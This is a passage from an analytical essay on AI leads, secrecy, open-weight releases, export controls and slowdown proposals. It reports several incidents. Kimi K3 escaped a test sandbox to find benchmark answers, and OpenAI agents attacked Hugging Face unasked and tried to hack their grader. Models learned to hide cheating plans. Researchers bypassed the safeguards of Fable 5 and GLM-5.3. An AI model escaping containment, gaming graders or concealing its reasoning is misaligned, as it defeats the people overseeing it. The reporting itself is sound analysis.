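Some of the efficiency growth surely comes from published work, so these figures are too high. If only half of the growth comes from the leader's secrets, the added lag is half as long.

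How long a follower waits for a secret method depends on how many developers are looking for it. Suppose a follower would take 12 months on average to rediscover the method alone, and a leak would also take 12 months on average. If each has a constant probability of happening at any time, the average wait is 1 / (1/12 + 1/12) = 6 months. If three equally able developers are also looking and publish whatever they find, the wait falls to 1 / (4/12 + 1/12) = 2.4 months. With efficiency growing 3-fold a year, this shorter wait cuts the lag that secrecy adds from 2.4 months to one. A few followers that publish, as DeepSeek does, therefore make the leader's secrecy less valuable against all the others.

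The record since GPT-4 is consistent with secrecy having a small effect on capability gaps. Leading American developers have disclosed much less about training since 2023, yet the lag of Chinese models peaked at 14 months in May 2024, and most later estimates are half that or less. Distillation may have hidden a larger effect by giving followers some of the benefit of methods they couldn't read about.

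Failed experiments may stay secret longest, because a finished product doesn't reveal them. MiniMax and Z.ai spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, so a list of the leaders' failed experiments could save them a lot of compute, though nobody has measured how much. Methods that followers never obtained would matter more than ones they obtained late, because they would lengthen the lag every year instead of adding a fixed number of months.

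### Attackers and defenders

A published method can also help criminals or hostile states, or the people trying to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe describe when each side benefits more. Attackers gain from a publication if they can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a release. A scientific insight helps expert groups most, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

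Defenders gain from publication if they didn't already know about the problem and can fix it easily. This is usually the case with software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and many computers install it automatically. By contrast, publishing the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does little to help people protect themselves from nuclear weapons. AI misuse is often hard to defend against because it exploits ordinary social behavior. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can change people's habit of trusting a voice they know. Software that detects AI-generated material offers limited help, since attackers can test their output against it and use whatever it misses.

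Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than it does in computer security. They deliberately leave out the benefits of publishing other than security, so their conclusion isn't a general case for secrecy. They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and argue that researchers should choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow.

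The idea of a Goldilocks zone comes from work on misuse, but it applies equally well to competition between developers. Close rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic would soon find most of each other's methods on their own, and a university laboratory doesn't have the chips to use many of them. Publication probably most helps developers that have large clusters and good engineers but are some months behind, such as the leading Chinese companies and xAI.

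### Safety research

A leader benefits when its competitors adopt its safety methods, because one of them will probably have an equally capable model within months. Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI researchers reported that punishing a model for writing down its plans to cheat could teach it to hide them. Any developer can act on this finding, and it doesn't make anyone's model much more capable. Cotra writes that it is very hard, socially and legally, for competitors to share such details privately, and that they learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish.

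Some research helps both safety and capability. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and became one of the main methods used to train ChatGPT. Defenders can learn what to prepare for from a test that brings out a model's hacking skills, but developers can also train on it. A company that explains how it detects distillation helps other companies protect themselves, but also tells distillers what to avoid.

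Developers can sometimes publish the useful part of their research and leave out the dangerous part, such as by reporting that a safeguard failed without describing the attack that defeated it. They can also share the details only with other researchers, an option Shevlane and Dafoe mention. Neither approach works for a method that makes models both safer and more capable. Such a method is probably worth publishing if the safety benefit is large, since secrecy would protect the commercial advantage for only a few months.

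### The case for openness

Other researchers can find mistakes in published work. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule of 2022 corrected a rule that OpenAI had published two years earlier. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI recovered the data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that one of the paper's three estimates was wrong. Publication also keeps academic research going, because hardly any university can afford to train a large model and study its internals.

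Outside criticism is probably most valuable on safety. Developers get constant feedback on whether a model is useful, but Bostrom argued that they can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. He added that outsiders may put a larger share of their effort into safety than developers do, because they gain less from a more capable model.

Another argument for openness is that it spreads power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, wrote that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create human-level AI and choose its values. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, but he also feared that many independent groups would have dangerous technology and nobody could coordinate them. Using the best methods takes a lot of chips, so openness about methods would spread power more to large companies and governments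 than to the public.

### The redactions in METR's report

The conflict between keeping a lead and allowing scrutiny is clearest in METR's assessment of Anthropic. The company redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

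Anthropic doesn't always use its right to redact. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the danger that Anthropic's models might misbehave when a lot is at stake. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. However, the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, and a competitor would learn less from a review of misbehaviour than from evidence about how Anthropic does research so quickly. Earlier reviews of Anthropic's research speed also relied on private evidence. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, the company supplied internal monitoring results and details of a staff survey in a non-public document.

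Companies can also leave out information that would be of little use to a competitor. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report claimed a speed-up of less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", though it also described the central estimate as more likely too high than too low. The added caveat would have shown readers how uncertain the company was, and it probably would not have helped anyone build a better model.

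In late November a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the withheld material is commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition before public safety.

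Anthropic's argument has some merit. Its chief executive has called on the industry to slow down, and that would become harder if several developers behind it learned how to double their speed. Sharing a confidential copy also carries some risk, since in 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook emails that a Californian court had sealed. But the argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor.

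Cotra, who works at METR, argued before the assessment appeared that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Delayed publication might satisfy both sides better than permanent secrecy. If inside knowledge is worth only about 2.5 months, as Buck and Anders guess, Anthropic could release most of the redacted evidence after six months without losing much of its lead. That would be too late to affect decisions about the models METR assessed, but other researchers could then check whether METR's conclusions were sound.

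## Releasing, restricting and withholding models

A developer that keeps its methods secret still has to decide who may use the finished model. It can publish the weights, let anyone use the model through an app or other paid service, give access only to selected users, or keep the model for its own staff. The table shows the likely effects of each choice when the leader makes it. "Other users" are people and organisations without a research team that could build a frontier model.

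| Choice | What a rival developer gains | What other users gain | Can the leader reverse it? | Effect on lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | the finished model, to run, retrain or learn from | a model they can run privately and alter | no | ends the lead in that model at once |
| General access | outputs to train on and a research tool to rent | most of its abilities, within the provider's safeguards | yes, except for outputs already collected | shortened by distillation, though sales pay for more chips |
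| Selected users | little, unless one of them leaks | no access, but perhaps safer software | mostly | mostly kept, and defenders can use it |
| Internal use only | little, unless staff leak or thieves get in | nothing | yes, by releasing the model later | mostly kept, but outsiders can't use it |

### When a follower publishes its weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from followers, and their releases have a different effect. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and publishes its best model. The leader already has a better one, so it learns a few methods at most, and publishing doesn't change the follower's own abilities. The gap between the two stays at about six months, although other trailing developers can now build on the published model.

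People who could never have trained such a model gain far more. A hospital, a university or a criminal gang can download it and have the same model as the follower. They could probably already rent a stronger model from the leader, but only on the leader's terms. They can run a downloaded model in private, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can take it away from them. The release therefore nearly closes the gap between developers and everyone else but hardly changes the gap between leader and follower.

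Hardware accounts for most of the public's remaining gap. Even at four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 gigabytes, the memory of about 18 H100 chips. Few people own that much hardware, but others can rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

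Saxe applies this distinction to crime in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that criminals could run a capable model on their own machines to manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in. On this view, a restricted frontier model matters less to them than a somewhat weaker one that no provider can monitor.

A leader can also publish weights without giving up its lead, by choosing a weaker model. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 and GPT-5 scored 150. At 14 points a year, that difference is about eight months of progress. An open model that Alibaba had released in July scored 145.8, so OpenAI's release gave competitors little they didn't already have.

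### Chinese open releases

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai first gave access to the model only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, but the delay lasted weeks at most, and the weights were out by early September.

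Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and has trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring depend on whoever runs the model, so they don't apply when an attacker runs a private copy. The refusal training stays with the weights, but researchers have shown that retraining can remove it surprisingly easily, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), they found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

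Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, less capable of cyberattacks by removing material about them from the training data before it published the weights. It released the model through its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

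| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the hacking material erased 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the new model had gained, or about a sixth. The effect was probably limited because general coding ability carries over to hacking. The released model also scored below an open model that DeepSeek had already published. An attacker who wanted the strongest open model on this test could use DeepSeek's, so Moonshot's restraint would have mattered more if DeepSeek had also held back.

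Other companies no longer publish their best weights. Meta built its reputation in AI on the open Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark as available only through the company's own service. It lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, although Alibaba still publishes the weights of other models. A company has less reason to give away its best model once customers will pay for it. If the leading Chinese developers followed Alibaba, the measured lag of open-weight models would grow even if the developers fell no further behind.

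### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic (2026) said the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It wanted the organisations behind important software to be able to fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar model.

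How long a head start such a programme gives depends on three delays:

**head start = follower's lag + follower's release delay − leader's delay**

The follower's lag is the time between the leader having a model and an open-weight developer having an equal one. The release delay is how long that developer then waits before publishing the weights, and the leader's delay is how long the leader waits before giving defenders access. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February, and its partners got it six weeks later. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about six months after 24 February. If the two models are equal at hacking, defenders had about four and a half months with Mythos Preview before an equal model was published.

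GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may not be quite equal. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 56. But Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on its broader index of cyber skills. Counting back from August, that would make it comparable to models released before Mythos Preview, and the head start would be longer than if the two were equal.

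Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), some of the flaws would have helped an attacker break out of the browser's sandbox, which confines code from websites. Mozilla's usual automated testing rarely catches such flaws.

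Fixing the flaws was slower. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and published the status of the serious flaws.

| Stage, by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Experts had confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers as serious | 530 |
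| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. If the experts' confirmation rate held for the rest, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them. These figures come from six weeks into the programme, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. It may also have missed unannounced patches. But some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

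The software industry usually gives a maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. A head start of four and a half months is only one and a half times as long, and users then have to install the update. That head start therefore helps a company like Mozilla, which has paid engineers and automatic updates, much more than it helps a volunteer project. Money and staff for volunteer projects might have protected more people than an extra month of restricted access.

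Generally available models also helped defenders. Over three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. The restricted model, Mythos Preview, was better at finding the most sophisticated flaws, but Opus 4.7 reached many organisations outside the 50 partners.

### The Firefox test

In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers tested what attackers could do with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the fix becomes public before most users receive it, which can reveal the flaw to attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes that had not yet shipped into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the user's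 computer.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole project cost more than $100,000 because the researchers first had to experiment and build a realistic test environment. Somebody starting from nothing would therefore spend more than $1,000 on a first attack. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after roughly another $100,000. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the work. The researchers told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that the model had found, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October.

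Leading developers' closed models could already do this kind of work, but now anyone can do it with a model they have downloaded. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches. That result isn't directly comparable with GLM-5.3's, because GLM-5.3 had to break each release and could choose among the available fixes.

The test also exposes a weakness in the strategy behind Project Glasswing. Defenders who find flaws faster also publish more fixes, and each published fix can help an attacker until users have installed it. Mozilla had repaired hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview, which may have made the attacks harder, but GLM-5.3 still broke every Firefox version the researchers tried. Both browsers now ship updates every week, while GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until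 they are ready to ship. They don't claim to know whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

### Arguments for open weights

Supporters of open weights worry about a few companies controlling the technology. According to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. One counterargument is that a few companies still decide which weights to publish, as Meta and Alibaba have shown. Users keep the models they have already downloaded, but those fall further behind newer ones every month.

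Independence also has practical benefits. A provider can change a closed model without telling anyone. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on what the model would do, after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips avoids this problem, can keep its data in-house and usually pays less.

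Open models may push down the prices other developers charge. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because it was short of compute, but reversed that decision in July. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the reversal mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps, to a lesser extent, to the open model Kimi K3. This fits the size of the gaps, since a closed model a few weeks behind puts more pressure on the leader than an open one several months behind. Open models probably matter more for work that doesn't need the best model.

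Researchers outside the companies need a model's weights to study how it works internally or how its behaviour changes with further training. They can do much of this work on a year-old model, so their need for weights is a stronger reason to publish older or weaker models than to publish each new one immediately. Some safety problems, however, may appear only in the most capable models. Developers could let outside researchers study the weights of those models on secure machines, but the researchers would then depend on the developers' permission.

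Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not just a few closed-model companies and their partners. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 helps defenders as well as attackers. Which side benefits more depends largely on how quickly defenders can act on what they find and, judging by the patching figures from May, that speed currently gives attackers the advantage.

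Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly attributed attack is some evidence that the immediate danger was smaller than Anthropic suggested. But victims rarely know which model an attacker used, and a privately run model leaves no records with a provider. A month is also a short time for criminals to change their tools and for investigators to notice.

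Each side's position matches its commercial interests. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants more open American models, and Nvidia sells chips that companies need to run their own models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urges caution, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. This doesn't make either man wrong, but independent measurements by Epoch AI and government testers deserve more weight than either company's claims.

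### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, wherever they lived. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

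The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If that is right, attackers could still get elsewhere everything the order withheld. But these are Anthropic's own findings, and the government may have worried more about what the next bypass would reveal.

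Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocks routine coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. The department approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

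The episode shows that a government or developer can reverse general access to a model. Anthropic withdrew a model worldwide, changed its safeguards and brought it back in 19 days, which it could not have done if it had published the weights. On 16 June, four days into the ban, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Washington had no similar way to recall it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 spreading through Silicon Valley while the administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's model.

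The order had mixed effects on lead time. It briefly stopped competitors from training on Fable 5's outputs, and it narrowed the gap between the best American and Chinese models available to the public, though it did not change what developers could build. But it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as DW notes, so it may have slowed the leader's research. It interrupted defenders' work with Mythos 5 and gave customers outside the United States a good reason to prefer models that American officials cannot switch off, which are often Chinese.

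### Keeping a model for internal use

If a leading developer keeps its best model to itself, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing in November, competitors cannot train on the model's outputs or pay to use it. The developer can still use the model for its own research, so its lead could grow.

The first cost of withholding a model is lost revenue. A developer that doesn't sell its best model has less money to spend on chips, and when two leaders are only weeks apart, its customers can switch to the other. The competition that kept Fable 5 in Anthropic's subscriptions would make it hard for either company to withhold a model alone. An agreement between them, or a rule that applied to both, would remove that pressure, but only until a follower offered something as good.

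Keeping a model internal doesn't remove every danger to outsiders. A model that acts on a computer can cause trouble while its developer or an evaluator is testing it. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to look for a benchmark's answers online. If a company also doesn't disclose what its model can do, customers, governments and other developers have no reason to prepare.

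If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview internal until a follower published an equal model, its technical lead would have been about the same, but defenders' head start would have been zero under the head-start formula. Anthropic's own engineers could have looked for flaws in other people's software, but Mozilla and the other partners would have had to wait for reports instead of using the model to search their own code. Internal use therefore makes most sense for a short period of testing, or for a model whose safeguards and security aren't yet good enough for even a few outside users. After that, defenders lose a month of working with the model for each month it stays internal.

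## How much time a lead gives for safety work

Restricting a model gives defenders a few months' head start on attackers. A leader can also use its lead to slow down, so researchers have longer to find problems in current models before anyone builds stronger ones.

To use its lead for safety work, the leader has to know roughly how far ahead it is. Analysts put Kimi K3 from a couple of weeks to eleven months behind, and both sides may have stronger models they haven't released. The lead also has to hold against every close rival. Epoch AI's seven-month average measures the gap between the best American models and the best Chinese ones, but in September OpenAI's best public model led Anthropic's by only two points on the ECI, or four to seven weeks of progress. If OpenAI had dropped to half speed, Anthropic would have caught up in two to three months, and the frontier would have kept moving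 at Anthropic's pace. The American companies can use the seven months for safety work only if they all slow down together.

A lead helps with safety only if the leading company spends the extra time on safety work. The company can just as easily use that time to win customers or get further ahead.

### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety a leader can afford. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

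**score = c − s**

The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the most safety the leader can choose without losing the race is

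**leader's safety = Δ / e**

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it can double its safety level to 0.6. Only the gap to the second team matters, so a long lead over the third does nothing for safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't even know that. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2, meaning that capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

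| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, a disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them, and more information about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that knows another team is close behind has to cut its own safety. One exception is that extra teams lower the risk of disaster when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a strong team is then more likely to win.

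The model assumes a single race with one winner and one chance of disaster. Real developers release new AI models every few weeks, and they can learn from small failures before a large one. The model also leaves out agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share technology or agree on common aims. Publishing how capable each developer's AI models are may tempt a trailing developer to cut corners, but it can also help agreements work, because developers can't hold each other to a slowdown if they can't see what the others are doing.

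### How long a leader can slow down

The race model does not include time, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate, in months, of how much time a lead gives for safety work. The calculation is an illustration, not a published result or a forecast.

Let one step be the progress that either side makes in a month at full speed. The leader is G steps ahead and slows to a fraction p of full speed. A share d of the follower's progress derives from the leader, through distillation, copied methods or the use of its models, and that share slows down along with the leader. The follower then moves at (1 − d) + dp steps a month. Subtracting the leader's speed, p, shows that the gap closes by (1 − d)(1 − p) steps a month, so

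**catch-up time = G / ((1 − d)(1 − p)) months**

Each month the leader falls 1 − p steps short of where it would have been. By the time the follower catches up, the total is

**delay gained = G / (1 − d) months**

The total delay doesn't depend on p. A leader that stops completely uses up its lead quickly, while one that slows a little uses it up over years. The table uses a lead of seven months.

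| Derived share d | Delay gained | Catch-up time at 80% speed | Catch-up time at half speed | Catch-up time at a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 35 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 9 months | 47 months | 19 months | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 70 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 28 months | 140 months | 56 months | 28 months |

The gap between the two countries has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, so with d = 0 the delay could be anything in that range. These figures also assume the leader uses up its whole lead. If it wanted to stay three months ahead, it could use only four of its seven months, and with d = 0.5 the delay would be eight months instead of 14.

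If companies can't tell how large their lead is, they could slow down for too long and fall behind. For example, if American companies believed their lead was seven months and ran at half speed for 14 months, but the lead was really four months, they would end up three months' progress behind (with d = 0).

AI systems that do research could help either the leader or the follower. If AI agents let the leader make two steps of progress a month while the follower makes one, the leader can drop to half speed and keep its full lead. But if the leader stops using its best models for research and works at half its earlier speed of one step a month, while the follower uses its own models to reach 1.5 steps a month, the leader loses a seven-month lead in seven months and delays its own progress by only 3.5 months.

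The follower's government may also see an American slowdown as its chance and react. It could put most of its chips in one company, which would speed up the follower, or pay for the data that its developers used to get from American models, which would shrink d.

The formula also assumes that the follower slows down at once. A follower seven months behind still has better models to learn from, so it might keep its full speed until it caught up, which would take 14 months with the leader at half speed. After that it would have nothing better to copy, and with d = 0.5 it could advance at only half speed, the same as the leader. American companies would have lost their lead, but they could stay at half speed indefinitely without being overtaken. *America First* similarly argues that developers that depend on the frontier for their progress may be able to keep up with it but not take the lead.

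### How much of the follower's progress depends on the leader

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that people who want to slow down should care less about today's gap than about what the gap would become during a slowdown. They consider a case where no deal with China is possible and American companies limit their own pace anyway. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, based on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and help from American models.

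Their derived part includes smuggled compute, so it is broader than d in the formula. If American companies slowed down, distillation would yield less each month because the teacher models would be improving more slowly, but smugglers would deliver as many chips as before. Smuggled compute therefore counts as homegrown in the formula, unless the government uses the slowdown to enforce its export controls better.

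tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it is plausibly a large influence that American companies can do something about. How much blocking it would help depends on how distillation works. Suppose a follower needs a steady supply of new outputs for 30% of its progress. With the leader at half speed, the follower catches up in 20 months and the delay is 10. If the leader also cuts off the outputs completely, the follower drops to 70% of full speed, takes 35 months, and the delay grows to 17.5.

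But an effective block may set followers back only once, by perhaps two to five months. A seven-month lead would then become nine to twelve months, and the delay would grow by the same amount. This view fits the evidence on compute savings better than the first. The first view could still be true of the hardest skills, where a follower may have no other source of good examples. Nobody has measured d, and the rough evidence on distillation is consistent with anything from a small share to perhaps a half.

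*America First* also suggests that if Chinese progress depends on publicly released American models, American companies could slow followers and keep their lead by delaying releases while continuing to improve their models in-house. This would protect the public from misuse for longer, but it would do little to prevent a company from losing control of a model during development, because the strongest models would be developed just as soon.

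### Amodei's proposals

The most prominent plan for using the lead comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. Second, in a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

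He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when some researchers first called for one, because models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way, so safety researchers would have had little to study. They have plenty to study in today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

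- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this needs government support, because competitors that agree to hold back may break the law.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

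According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. This is a problem for his plan because a seven-month lead gives only seven months for safety work if Chinese progress is independent. For the same lead to give a year, 42% of Chinese progress would have to derive from American companies, and for two years, 71%.

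The other way to get a year or two is to start with a longer lead, such as the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic called for in a May paper. Anthropic warns there that a close race would pressure governments as well as companies, making governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful if they led. As of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. CAISI found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

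American companies can slow down and still extend their lead only if policy slows Chinese developers by more than the American companies slow themselves. The controls so far have probably added only a few months to the lead.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, the most concrete of the five, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

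Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait itself. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate what both waits would achieve. His estimates are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he generously assumes it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
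|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

If only American companies waited and Chinese progress didn't slow, the longer wait would use up 50% to 70% of a seven-month lead by the second milestone. It would use up almost all of a four-month lead or leave American companies as much as a month behind. The proposal is therefore close to the most the United States could do alone, unless Chinese developers depend heavily on American models.

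### Critics who want a longer slowdown

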